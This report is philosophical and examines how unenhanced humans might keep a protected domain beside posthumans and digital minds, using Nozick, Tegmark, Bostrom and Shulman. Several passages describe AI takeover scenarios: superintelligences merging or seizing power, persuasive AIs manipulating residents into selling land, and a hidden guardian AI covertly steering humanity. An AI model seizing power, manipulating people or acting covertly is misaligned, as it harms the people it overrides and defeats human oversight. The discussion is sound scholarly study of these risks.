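# Coexistence of baseline humans and posthumans under a protective order

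## What is the settlement, and what would it mean for it to last?

The coexistence of baseline humans and posthumans is a problem in political philosophy and the study of the long-term future. Some people may one day use technology to raise their health, intelligence or emotional range far beyond what anyone can reach now, and conscious minds that run on computers may also exist. Other people will decline to change. Several writers have proposed dividing the world between the two groups, so that those who stay as they are keep a guaranteed place and everyone else is free to transform. The difficulty is that only the posthuman side would keep growing more powerful.

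### The parties

Under such a settlement, a town of twenty thousand people might lie in a river valley. They have children in the usual way, live eighty or ninety years, and work with machines they understand. The people over the ridge have grandparents who came from the same town, but they have stopped ageing and talk among themselves in a language nobody in the valley can learn. Further off, halls of computers house several billion minds. Some began as scans of human brains and others as AI programs, and many think a thousand times faster than a person. Either group could take the valley in an afternoon, but a power stronger than all of them enforces a rule against it. The same power stops the town from locking up a daughter who wants to cross the ridge, so she can use her right to leave.

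The townspeople are baseline humans, people who, by choice or by birth, keep roughly the biology and capacities humans have today. The valley, with the resources and rights that go with it, is their protected domain. The rules and the power that enforces them make up a protective order. The enforcing power, which may be an AI or an institution, is its guardian.

Writers use "posthuman" in very different senses. This report follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. The paper lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as an ear for music or a sense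 of humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. Origin doesn't matter, so an AI that was never human can qualify. The definition tracks power only loosely, though power is what baseline humans have to worry about. A woman who is still fit at 170 but has an ordinary mind counts as posthuman, yet she is no more of a threat to them than they are to each other.

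*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, 50% that someone will have created one by 2050, and 65% by 2100. If the first digital mind is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040, the median guess was that within five years such minds could together have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans. The sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously, as Caviola and Saad warn. A highly capable AI without subjective experience is not a digital mind by this definition, but it could still overrun the valley, so a protective order would have to bind it too.

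Enhancement comes in degrees, which makes it hard to write rules that depend on who counts as posthuman. Bostrom describes a person who changes step by step. At first her sore knee heals, her skin looks younger, she finds hard reading easier, and she remembers names when she wants them, all within the natural human range. Much later she celebrates her 170th birthday and speaks a language, grown out of English, for thoughts that unaugmented humans cannot have. She became posthuman somewhere in between, but no single step made her so, and "greatly exceeding" sets no numerical threshold. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, imagine a far future whose inhabitants form a spectrum from biological to non-biological, which would make the line even harder to draw.

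So somebody has to decide where the legal line falls. A community that welcomes medicine but bars enhancement must decide, for example, whether a drug is a cure when it restores an old man's memory and an enhancement when a student takes it. A later council can revise that decision.

### Who owns what, and who enforces it

The best-known philosophical model for such an arrangement is Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, in which people freely form, join and leave communities under a common power that only prevents coercion. *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), is the most convenient source of concrete designs. It sketches twelve possible futures in which superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) either exists or has been prevented. In four of them, ordinary humans live in some safety beside stronger beings or under one.

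The scenario Tegmark calls the libertarian utopia is the closest to the valley. Competing superintelligences own most of the machine zones, where nearly all computing happens. Humans, cyborgs, robots and uploads (human minds moved onto computers) share the mixed zones. A small fraction of humanity lives in human-only zones, which ban enhanced organisms and any machine with general intelligence at or above human level. These zones exist because groups of humans banded together early on and forbade selling property there to non-humans. The only law anywhere protects the private property of humans and AIs alike. The superintelligences have agreed among themselves to uphold it, and nobody else can challenge them.

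Tegmark doubts that this would come about, let alone last. He reports that most AI researchers expect superhuman AI to be easier to build than an enhanced or digital human brain. If it comes first, people may never make cyborgs or uploads. Even if they do, he sees no reason why several superintelligences should stay in balance for thousands of years, when they could merge or the smartest could take over. He also finds it unclear why machines that don't need humans would respect human property. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested that AIs would respect humans for creating them. Tegmark replies that we shouldn't assume machines feel gratitude as humans do, and that even humans, who do feel it, use birth control against the "goals" of the DNA that made them.

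The domain could also disappear without anyone breaking the law. Superhumanly persuasive AIs could get residents to campaign for the right to sell land, and Tegmark points out that even a die-hard opponent of technology might sell some to save a sick child. Or the residents, being educated and busy, might have too few children and die out within a few millennia. Tegmark's own economics makes the land sales look more worrying than he suggests. The human-only zones are comfortable partly because their economy is mostly separate from that of the machines, which want nothing the residents make. But land is the one human possession that machines in the mixed zones do want to buy, so they would have a reason to buy it in the human-only zones too.

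*Against Coercion* (2026) aims to give the strong a stake in the rules by granting each AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. A violent takeover would then be a poor gamble for an AI that is already secure, and if one tried it anyway, the remaining humans and AIs would share an interest in stopping it. This addresses Tegmark's worry about one AI seizing everything, but it does less to protect the valley, since AIs that would unite to defend themselves might not do the same for twenty thousand farmers.

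The egalitarian utopia, which Tegmark takes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, keeps the peace by abolishing property. Robots build whatever people ask for from freely shared designs, and a government pays everyone a basic income for goods and rent, partly so that nobody can hoard land. Policing relies on Vertebrane, a network of optional neural implants whose computers can switch off a person's muscles if a crime looks imminent. No superintelligence exists in this world, so the gap in power between baseline humans and their enhanced neighbours is smaller. Tegmark thinks it may not stay that way, since the novel never explains why superintelligence hasn't arrived. Vertebrane itself might become superintelligent, as might people who already live almost wholly in virtual worlds, if they uploaded and kept scaling up their minds. He suggests a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose sole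 aim is to prevent another with as little interference as possible. This would protect baseline humans by limiting how powerful anyone else could become, which would make the settlement closer to a ban.

Under the benevolent dictator, a single superintelligence runs the world. Ownership hardly matters, because the AI's machines supply all goods and the AI decides how to divide the Earth. Its sectors suit different tastes and include a traditional sector where people live off the land without fear of famine, religious sectors with strict rules, and a virtual sector that people enter through implants. Some rules apply everywhere, such as the bans on harming others and on building a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own rules, and a person who breaks one of these may choose permanent banishment instead of the punishment. Every child learns that other sectors exist and that moving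 is allowed. The AI enforces the rules through bracelets or implants that can watch, sedate or kill the wearer.

Tegmark's complaints about this world are mostly about how good life in it is, since many of its people find their lives pleasant but pointless. One complaint also bears on whether the settlement would last. Over time, more and more residents drift to the sectors that offer any experience they like, so the traditional sector could empty even if its guardian worked perfectly.

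The protector god is also a superintelligence, but it hides. It steps in only in ways that leave people feeling in charge of their own fate, and many doubt that it exists. Tegmark sets out no property rules for this world. Presumably people own what their own laws let them own, and the AI quietly prevents the worst disasters, for example by giving Hitler a stroke in the 1930s. To stay hidden, it must let some preventable suffering happen, and it may have to hold human technology back to keep its own far enough ahead. That restriction would affect anyone who wants to become posthuman, because the AI would find it much harder to hide from a much sharper mind. The risk for baseline humans is that they cannot appeal to a guardian they don't know about, or find out whether it has changed its aims.

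Of the four designs, only the one based on property rights sets no limit on transformation. It is also the one in which baseline humans most clearly depend on the goodwill of the posthumans they need protection from.

### Why not one rule for everyone

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* describes "bioconservatives", including Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who often argue for broad bans on enhancement because they fear it could debase people. Transhumanists want to leave the choice to individuals. Tegmark objects that only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban, because any group that defected would gain enough wealth and power to take over. He cites the First Opium War of 1839, in which China, which had invented gunpowder, stood no chance against Britain, which had developed firearms more aggressively. The valley's residents have given up a technology that their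 neighbours keep, so they are in China's position unless something restrains the neighbours.

Universal transformation raises a different problem, which is whether humans should accept replacement by something morally superior in every respect if all of them would die as a result. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) considers this question and finds strong intuitions on both sides. It proposes preserving Earth and its surroundings for existing life and remaking the rest of the reachable cosmos for the greatest moral value. This would concede little, because the Milky Way has an estimated hundred billion to a trillion stars and the universe has about as many galaxies. Even a reserve the size of our galaxy could leave almost everything else available to remake. The paper calls the case strong but not definitive, since someone who cares only about the greatest possible value still loses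 a little. Hans Moravec made a similar suggestion earlier in his speculative book *Robot* (1998), in which superior beings would pursue their goals away from Earth and leave it to ordinary humans.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make a similar calculation for a division of resources that gives 0.01% to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. By a standard that counts only total well-being, this division is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. Bostrom and Shulman would also give everyone the option of becoming posthuman, which would make staying baseline a real choice.

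The forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* adds that people who fear replacement will reason badly about what the future should contain, and that a guaranteed refuge on Earth or in the Solar System would let them think more clearly about the rest.

These are reasons to make the bargain while both sides still have something to offer, but they don't give the stronger side a reason to keep it afterwards.

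### Three tests of durability

Bostrom and Shulman argue that ordinary political stability would fall far short of what the settlement needs. If wars, revolutions and expropriations continue at their historical rate, but on the timescale of digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal lifespan. Suppose, for illustration, that a society goes through one such upheaval per century of its own experience, and its digital members live a thousand years for every calendar year. Someone in the valley would then have to survive eight hundred upheavals to reach eighty. The town also cannot rely on today's borders and title deeds, since most of the Solar System's resources lie in outer space. A society that reached those resources first could soon dwarf the others and leave them powerless in any conflict.

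A charter can also stay in force after the people it protects are gone. In the sections that follow, a settlement counts as lasting only if it passes three tests.

For the settlement to last, members must keep choosing to live in the domain. Individuals may leave, and many probably will, but enough of each generation has to stay and raise children there, for reasons of their own. If neighbours persuade all the residents to sell their land and leave, the signed contracts are little evidence that the residents chose freely.

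The strong must leave the domain alone. This rules out conquest and slower encroachment, such as redrawing a boundary or redefining who counts as baseline. Their restraint has to last even if they merge, split or copy themselves into populations that never agreed to the settlement.

The enforcer must remain both able and willing to enforce the settlement. An enforcer that could overpower every party at the start may fall behind as posthumans improve, and one that keeps its strength may lose interest or acquire other aims. Tegmark notes that most human organisations fall apart within years or decades, and that only the Catholic Church has lasted two thousand years. This record is one reason some proposals assign enforcement to machines, such as treaty bots, which are AIs built to enforce an agreement exactly as the parties made it.

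## Does Nozick's framework for utopia work between very unequal parties?

Nozick presents his framework for utopia in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a minimal state, which only protects people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract. The last chapter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, gives a second argument for the same state. Nozick sets aside his moral arguments about rights, asks what the best possible world would be like, and arrives at a minimal state containing very different communities.

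Nozick was thinking of ordinary humans. In a footnote, he writes that only a short history should separate us from the inhabitants of utopia, and that "People are not to be transformed." Yet in another footnote he proposes a "genetic supermarket", where prospective parents would order traits for their children within certain moral limits. He likes the idea because no central body would decide what future humans are like. Several generations of customers could produce posthumans, so his scheme seems to permit an inequality that he never examines.

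### Worlds that people can leave

Suppose you could create a world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. Everyone you imagine has the same power, and they may stay with you or leave for worlds of their own, whose inhabitants may leave in turn. Nozick calls a world that everyone is free to leave an association, and a world that holds some people back an "east-berlin". People might keep leaving forever, or they might reach worlds that nobody wants to leave. In a stable association, no member can imagine another association that they would rather belong to and believe would last. It is therefore a best world for its members, by their own standards, among those that could last.

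The model covers every "rational creature", which for Nozick means any being with the properties that give humans their full rights. He doesn't say what those properties are, but posthumans would presumably have them, and many digital minds might too.

You can't make yourself absolute monarch of such a world and keep your subjects, because they would all prefer the same world without you. The same holds for any group that the rest would be better off without. Nozick's general condition is that an association is stable only if it contains no smaller group whose members would each be better off in an association made up only of themselves, since such a group would secede.

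The condition also affects what each member receives. No association will admit a newcomer who takes more from the others than he gives them. But he needn't accept much less than he gives, because people can imagine any number of rival associations, and one of them could offer him a little more. This competition raises what he receives to his marginal contribution, the difference his presence makes to the others. Members may choose another rule, such as equal shares, but only unanimously, since any dissenter can leave for a world of people who agree with him.

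Nozick admits that these arguments are intuitive and too simple. He doesn't prove that stable associations exist, and he describes a case in which they don't. If a community of *n* members produces *n*² units of well-being and divides them equally, each member gets *n*, so people will always leave for a larger community. Digital minds might behave like this if they gained from every additional mind they linked with.

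For the most part, Nozick's model predicts that baseline humans and posthumans would live in separate communities. Nozick thinks people prefer companions whose talents are different from their own but equally great, and a baseline human might contribute less to a posthuman community than its members give up to include him. But Nozick also notes that a member may gain far more from a community than the others give up for him. Posthumans could offer someone from the valley another century of health using resources they would never miss. The valley can't match that, so it will be stable only if enough residents want things that the posthumans can't supply.

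Nozick also has to close a loophole, because you could imagine people who want above all to live in your world, even as abject slaves, and who would therefore never leave. He forbids imagining people whose description logically implies that they most want to stay, or that they will obey a particular person. He also forbids giving someone a past that, according to your theory of psychology, will produce the same wants. The ban covers only consequences you know about, because you can't exploit a consequence you don't know about.

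### From imagined worlds to real communities

In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) reconstructs Nozick's argument in three steps: a utopia is the best of all possible worlds; no single world is best for everyone; so the only stable structure that can accommodate this is a meta-utopia, in which people build and join many worlds. Whether that structure remains stable when one community could overrun all the others is a separate question.

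Nozick also argues that even if one kind of society is best for everybody, people are too complicated for anyone to design it in advance, so they'll have to find it by trying things out. Communities experiment, members leave the ones they dislike, and good ideas spread. People can also return to a way of life that an earlier generation rejected, which is much harder in biological evolution.

This is a good argument for letting some people transform while others wait, since nobody knows much about what posthuman life would be like. But it works only if somebody keeps the baseline way of life going, and it is weaker if transformation is irreversible or people who have transformed can no longer explain it to those who haven't.

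Nozick lists four ways the real world differs from his model. People can't create the companions they would like, so some communities will find too few members. Moving and learning about other communities takes effort and resources. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Real communities also interfere with each other, whereas in the model one association affects another only by drawing away its members.

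Because communities can interfere with each other, the framework needs a common authority, mainly to stop some communities from invading others and seizing "their persons or assets". The authority also settles disputes that the communities can't settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick declines to say how to control an authority strong enough to do all this, because he has nothing to add to the usual literature on federations and checks and balances. That omission was reasonable when the communities were kibbutzim and communes, which any modern state could police, but controlling the authority is the hardest part of applying the framework to the valley and its neighbours.

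Leaving raises problems too. Nozick asks of a departing member, "What may he take out with him?", but gives no answer. He mentions people who owe the community something, such as a man it educated on the understanding that he would use his skills there. The answer could determine how much land the valley keeps. Suppose that in each generation a twentieth of the adults leave with an equal share of the land, and births replace them. After ten generations, the same number of people would be living on about 60% of the original land. If leavers take nothing, the valley keeps all its land, but someone who has farmed there for forty years may stay only because she can't afford to start again.

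Nozick argues that members who own their land jointly may decide together what rules apply on it. If they own it separately, they can keep a common rule only while every owner refuses every offer to break it, which he thinks is impossible to sustain. The ban on sales in Tegmark's human-only zones would therefore be safer if the residents owned the land jointly. They could then compensate people who leave with something other than land.

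A community can also change after people join it. A woman may join the valley because it bars enhancement, and then see the council reclassify memory implants as medicine. Nozick accepts that "leave if you don't like it" is a much weaker reply to her than "don't join" would have been. His remedy is a contract, signed on entry, that entitles members to compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure. Such a contract might make the council slower to redraw the line between cure and enhancement, but residents born in the valley would not have signed one.

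### Persuaders and conquerors

Nozick classifies utopians by what they want for other people. Existential utopians want their way of life to be available to those who choose it. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to adopt theirs, but won't use force. Imperialist utopians are willing to force everyone into one pattern. Existential and missionary utopians can support the framework, while imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

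Each type could appear among baseline humans or posthumans. A farmer who only wants the valley to survive is an existential utopian, and a posthuman who goes door to door describing the pleasures of a larger mind is a missionary. Someone who would ban enhancement everywhere is an imperialist in this sense, and so is a posthuman who would cure the valley's residents of ageing against their will.

The well-meaning imperialist may be the most dangerous. In a footnote, Nozick describes a utopian who thinks that one pattern is best even for corrupt people, that they will never choose it, and that nothing will ever make them less corrupt, so somebody has to impose it on them forever. A posthuman could reason the same way about the people of the valley, with "limited" in place of "corrupt", and she would have better evidence that they are limited than any human utopian has had about his neighbours.

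The framework forbids imperialists to impose their principles on others, but it lets them live together under those principles and go on wishing that everyone else did too. Critics have often missed this distinction, according to the philosopher Ralf Bader in *The framework for utopia*.

Bader also argues that the rule against imperialist conduct follows from the idea of utopia, without relying on morality. If utopia has to be best for each person, it can include only preferences that everyone could satisfy at once. Preferences about which community one belongs to can meet this condition, but preferences about how other people live can't, because two imperialists with different ideals can't both have their way. Imperialists therefore have a lasting grievance against the framework, and missionaries have a milder one.

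So the guardian has to tolerate neighbours who would like to abolish the settlement. If they are one small community among many, the guardian can handle them through ordinary policing. But if they are the strongest party and still growing, the valley is safe only while the guardian can still defeat them. Nothing in the chapter entitles the guardian to limit their growth as long as they behave.

### When stability is misleading

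In Nozick's imagined worlds, people stay because they can't think of anywhere better. Bader objects that people in real communities may stay for other reasons. Moving may be too expensive, or someone may be threatening them. They may also fail to coordinate with others who want to move, wrongly believe that a better community wouldn't last, or lack the willpower to go. Such a community is stable but isn't a utopia. Bader adds that a state with more than minimal powers might deal with some of these problems better, for example by making it cheaper to move.

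Posthuman wealth could make moving between communities almost free, but baseline humans would find it harder to know what they were choosing. Posthumans would have thoughts that no baseline human could follow, so baseline humans would largely be guessing when they decided whether to join a posthuman community.

Bader's more disturbing objection is that the test for stability depends only on what the people who exist at a given time want then, not on how they came to want it. A ruler could therefore produce a stable community by killing everyone who was dissatisfied, by forcing in people who would like it once they got there, or by brainwashing people until they liked it. Bader concedes that brainwashed people might well prefer a world where this didn't happen. But their community would still count as stable, because the test covers only whether they would rather belong to a different community,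 and they wouldn't.

Once one party can reshape minds, brainwashing is probably the most serious of these gaps. A guardian can forbid killing and count the dead. It can also find people who stay only because they are threatened, since they still want to leave and might manage to tell someone. But people whose preferences have been successfully changed have no complaint. If the neighbours made everyone in the valley long to transform, the valley would empty within a year. If the elders gave the young a drug that made them love farming, no one would ever leave. Both outcomes are utopian by this test, although neither shows that the residents chose for their own reasons.

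Nozick's ban on imagining contented slaves doesn't help, because it restricts only what people may imagine in the model. The real framework has no equivalent rule, and adding one would be hard. Nozick wanted to exclude only wants that the imaginer knows will follow from what he imagines, and his example of a theory that could provide such knowledge was operant conditioning, the shaping of behaviour by reward and punishment. A posthuman might be able to predict how almost any conversation would affect a farmer, so a rule against knowingly shaping people's wants would bar her from almost all conversation with him. A looser rule would have to separate persuasion from manipulation, and Nozick's chapter doesn't distinguish them.

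Digital minds reopen the loophole in its original form. Nozick listed our inability to create the people we want among the ways reality falls short of his model. Someone who could design minds to order would not have that limit, and could fill a community with beings who want above all to serve her.

Some obvious safeguards also conflict with the framework. The valley might want a year's delay before anyone transforms, so that the effect of a sales pitch can wear off. But Nozick rejects waiting periods and compulsory information programmes for people who join new communities as paternalistic. Residents could still agree to a delay as a condition of membership, since he lets people bind themselves by contract and even thinks a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery.

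Bader finds a contradiction in the book here. Under the theory of rights in the earlier parts, the community may hold a member to such a contract, but under the argument about utopia, doing so is coercion as soon as she no longer wants to stay.

The book's earlier parts can fill some of the gaps. They treat rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the right not to be killed as the standard example. Rewiring someone's brain without consent would presumably violate a right too, though merely being very persuasive might not. But if rights are needed to stop the killing, then they protect the valley and the argument about stable associations doesn't. Bader takes a similar view of the whole chapter, which he thinks is most charitably read as extra support for a minimal state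 that the rest of the book has already defended.

### The enforcer's own interests

In *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, Kukathas (2012) questions whether any state could play the part Nozick gives it. He argues that people could achieve this kind of utopia without a state but not within one. Mark Friedman sets out the argument and replies to it in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian.

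Kukathas first argues that even a minimal state has to collect taxes, which communities that produce little surplus might not survive. The valley is such a community. Its much richer neighbours could easily pay for the guardian, but the guardian would then depend on the party it most needs to restrain.

His next point, according to Natural Rights Libertarian, is that a state that protects the right to leave must decide how easy to make leaving. It might only let people leave the valley, or it might also pay for their journey and send someone to tell them about life outside. The number of people who left would depend on the policy, so the state would influence the valley's population whatever it did.

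Kukathas concludes that a state is never merely a framework. It offers its own way of life and has the power "to tax and restructure society in its own interests".

Friedman thinks this misses the point. Natural Rights Libertarian stresses that Nozick justified the state by showing how it could arise without violating anyone's rights. People in a state of nature would pay agencies to protect them, one agency would dominate, and after some further steps it would become a minimal state. How real states behave is a separate matter, and Friedman adds that the anarchies we know of are violent.

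That may be a fair defence of Nozick, but whether a settlement lasts depends on what the enforcer actually does. Nozick's account of protection agencies also assumes that everyone is vulnerable enough to need one. Posthumans who could defeat any agency the valley might hire would have no reason to become its customers, and if one agency came to dominate, it would be theirs. Even so, the valley would be worse off under anarchy, which Kukathas prefers, because nothing would stop its neighbours from quickly seizing it.

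### What can each side keep if it walks away?

Bader also points out that the argument about stable associations lacks a theory of property. The central authority is supposed to prevent communities from seizing each other's assets, but the argument provides no way to determine which assets belong to whom.

Nozick connects his stability condition with the core, an idea from game theory. A group blocks a division of goods if its members could all do better on their own, and the core is the set of divisions that no group can block. Nozick warns that economists' theorems about the core don't carry over directly to his model, which is more complicated, but in both, a group has reason to secede if its members could all do better on their own.

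Suppose that posthumans alone can produce 1,000 units of goods and baseline humans alone can produce 1. Together they can produce 1,001 + *g*, where *g* is what they gain by dealing with each other and is never negative. They can divide the total however they like. The baseline humans won't accept less than 1, because they could have that by leaving. The posthumans won't accept less than 1,000, which leaves at most 1 + *g* for the baseline humans. In the core, baseline humans therefore get between 1 and 1 + *g*.

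The posthumans' wealth doesn't by itself change the range of what baseline humans could receive. If the posthumans could produce a million units alone, and *g* stayed the same, baseline humans would still receive between 1 and 1 + *g*.

Competition decides where in the range the division falls. Nozick concluded that everyone would receive their marginal contribution, but that result depends on having rivals who bid. With only two parties, it's impossible whenever *g* is above zero, because the baseline humans' marginal contribution is 1 + *g* and the posthumans' is 1,000 + *g*, which add up to *g* more than there is to divide.

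Suppose instead that two posthuman communities, each able to produce 1,000 alone, compete for the valley's trade, and only one can have it. If either tried to keep part of *g*, the other could offer the valley a better deal, so the valley would receive exactly 1 + *g*. If they merged, the valley would lose that guarantee. Tegmark doubts that several superintelligences would stay separate for long, so baseline humans shouldn't count on this competition.

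Now suppose that the posthumans can seize the valley and produce what its residents used to produce there, without any loss to themselves. They can then get 1,001 without anyone's agreement, while the baseline humans, with nothing to work with, can get nothing on their own. The joint total is still 1,001 + *g*, so baseline humans receive between 0 and *g*. Both ends of their range have fallen by exactly their endowment. If the residents could reduce the posthumans' gain from conquest by half a unit, the top of the range would rise to *g* + 0.5, but the bottom would stay at 0.

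The loss is worst if the posthumans want only the land. If they could produce 50 units on it, a sale would raise the joint total to 1,050, so *g* would be 49. Under protection, the residents could sell it for any price from 1 to 50, or refuse. Without protection, the posthumans could get all 1,050 by force, so the residents get nothing in the core.

| Case | Posthumans alone | Baseline humans alone | Together | Baseline humans receive |
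|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment protected | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 + *g* | 1 to 1 + *g* |
| Endowment open to seizure | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001 + *g* | 0 to *g* |
| Posthumans want only the land, endowment protected | 1,000 | 1 | 1,050 | 1 to 50 |
| Posthumans want only the land, endowment open to seizure | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 | 0 |

All four cases have stable outcomes because nobody in them can do better by leaving, given what they could keep if they left. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* defines the core in terms of people reallocating "their own assets", which assumes they have assets and can keep them. The threat to secede, which is supposed to protect members from exploitation, does not protect people whose neighbours can follow them and take everything. The framework therefore presupposes the protection that its argument is meant to justify. Freedom to leave gives the valley's people bargaining power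 only if someone has already secured the valley's endowment.

The example also takes the size of that endowment as given. A valley that starts with 1 unit is as stable as one that starts with 100, so stability can't determine how much it should start with. The earlier parts of the book offer a basis for deciding, because there Nozick holds that people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received by voluntary transfer. Most of the Solar System has no owner yet, and the posthumans would reach it first. A rule of just acquisition would therefore seem to favour them, within the limits of a proviso that Nozick adapts from John Locke.

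## Would posthumans have stronger claims, and how could resources be divided?

Nozick's framework can't settle how large the valley's endowment should be, so another principle is needed. Equal shares for every person, perhaps the natural choice, may be hard to defend if a digital mind can copy itself a million times and each copy counts as a person. Each copy may also get far more well-being from a kilowatt-hour than a farmer gets from a loaf of bread, so if resources should go where they do the most good, the valley might have a claim to almost nothing.

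In an earlier chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined an extreme version of this, a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monster, and Nozick counted this against the theory. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could be such beings. They prefer the name "super-beneficiary", since "monster" is insulting to a being with great needs or an unusually good life. They also think the problem extends well beyond utilitarianism, since someone who would never rob the valley may still think that public money and unclaimed resources should go to whoever needs them most.

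Digital minds remain "largely hypothetical," according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), so people still have some choice about which kinds to create.

### Getting more from less

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which a digital mind could derive more well-being from resources than a human does. The first is that software can be copied quickly, and a society can keep building hardware for as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could therefore happen in a fraction of one lifetime. If that growth continued until wages only just covered the cost of running another mind, those wages might be too low for a human to live on. Owners might also delete older minds to make room for newer versions. Huge numbers of minds would then die young when they could have lived for a very long time, which would give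 them a strong claim to the resources they need to keep running.

The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that copying doesn't belong on the list. If a billion copies each get as much from a unit of energy as a human does, they have a billion claims, but none is stronger than the farmer's. A rule against unlimited copying could therefore limit the number of claims, but it wouldn't affect their strength.

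The second path, a lower cost of living, does strengthen individual claims. Digital minds don't need houses or farmland, and don't fall ill or age. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. In a shortage, that energy could support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. They give little evidence about the actual costs, as the forum post complains, and mostly assume that computer hardware will keep getting cheaper.

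Thinking faster could also give posthumans stronger claims. Computer chips already cycle millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a humanlike digital mind might think thousands, perhaps even millions, of times faster than a person. If it lived through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, Shulman and Bostrom would count that as a thousand years of life. At first, doubling the speed would take roughly double the hardware, so a digital mind, unlike a biological human, could keep turning money into extra years at a nearly constant rate until it approached the limits of the technology. Some philosophers doubt that a longer felt duration means more well-being, and on their view speed would strengthen a claim much less.

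Speed also benefits minds that already exist. Suppose the daughter who crossed the ridge becomes an upload and then runs a hundred times faster. She gains a great deal, and people can care about her without believing in a duty to create happy new beings.

Posthumans might also have stronger claims if they had a wider hedonic range, meaning they could feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce, but this is more speculative. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sexual encounter affects those chances as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer designing a mind could make its pleasures as good as torture is bad. The forum post expresses doubt that the maximum intensity of pleasure can differ between minds. It also suggests that a mind that never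 tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, which would be a poor life on any view that values a balance of different goods.

Any one of the nine paths would be enough to support the conclusion, so it is fairly robust even though several of them are doubtful. The lower cost of living probably gives the strongest support, because it doesn't depend on a particular theory of well-being.

Forecasters have been more sceptical about individual minds with an enormous capacity for well-being. Caviola and Saad also asked their respondents about the world ten years after the first digital mind, again assuming that it arrives by 2040. The median respondent expected only 7.5% of all digital well-being to come from minds with over a thousand times a typical human's capacity for it, and the most common answer was zero. But the median forecast was that digital minds would by then have as much collective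 capacity for well-being as a trillion humans, so respondents seem to have expected an enormous number of fairly ordinary minds. This shouldn't reassure the valley's residents much, because a mind with a human's capacity for well-being that runs on a hundredth of the energy is also a super-beneficiary by Shulman and Bostrom's definition, and the survey question didn't cover such minds.

### A higher moral status

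So far, everyone's well-being has counted equally. A super-patient is a being with higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. Suppose a farmer and a posthuman are both in pain and there is only one dose of painkiller. If the posthuman should get it because it would give her ten times as much relief, her claim is that of a super-beneficiary. If she should get it even though it would give both of them the same relief, she must be a super-patient.

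Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) allows for posthumans to have stronger claims than baseline humans. As Shulman and Bostrom report, Kagan weights an interest, such as avoiding a certain amount of suffering, by the status of whoever has it, and bases status on psychological capacities and potential. Posthumans could therefore have higher status than humans if their capacities exceeded the human level.

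Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, describes how Jeff McMahan reaches a similar conclusion by considering when killing is permissible. Most people think it is wrong to sacrifice an innocent person for the greater good, except in extreme emergencies, such as when a few workers must die to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. On this view, humans are highly but not absolutely inviolable, and some other being could be more so. Saving enough humans to justify sacrificing one human might not justify sacrificing one of these beings.

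The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that no moral status is higher than personhood. A person is someone who can act on reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable. Some people are much better at this than others, but we don't conclude that they matter more. As Buchanan puts it (quoted by Agar), "what matters is whether one has the capacity in question." On this view, a posthuman who reasons superbly is an enhanced person with the same status as any other person.

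Agar answers that the threshold might be weak. A language school sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Small differences between intermediate students don't change their class, but a large enough improvement does. Similarly, all humans with the capacities of persons might be in one class and posthumans in the next.

Buchanan asks what would qualify a being for a higher moral status than persons have. Agar replies that we should expect not to know. If the requirement is a way of reasoning, anyone who understood it could reason that way, at least haltingly, and would already qualify. Agar still offers two indirect reasons to believe in a higher status. First, we already recognise three levels of status, for rocks, for animals such as sheep, and for persons. Since practical reasoning can improve without limit, a fourth level above us is likely. Second, if sincere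 beings much cleverer than us told us that they had a higher status, we should defer to them, as a mediocre mathematician defers to a good one.

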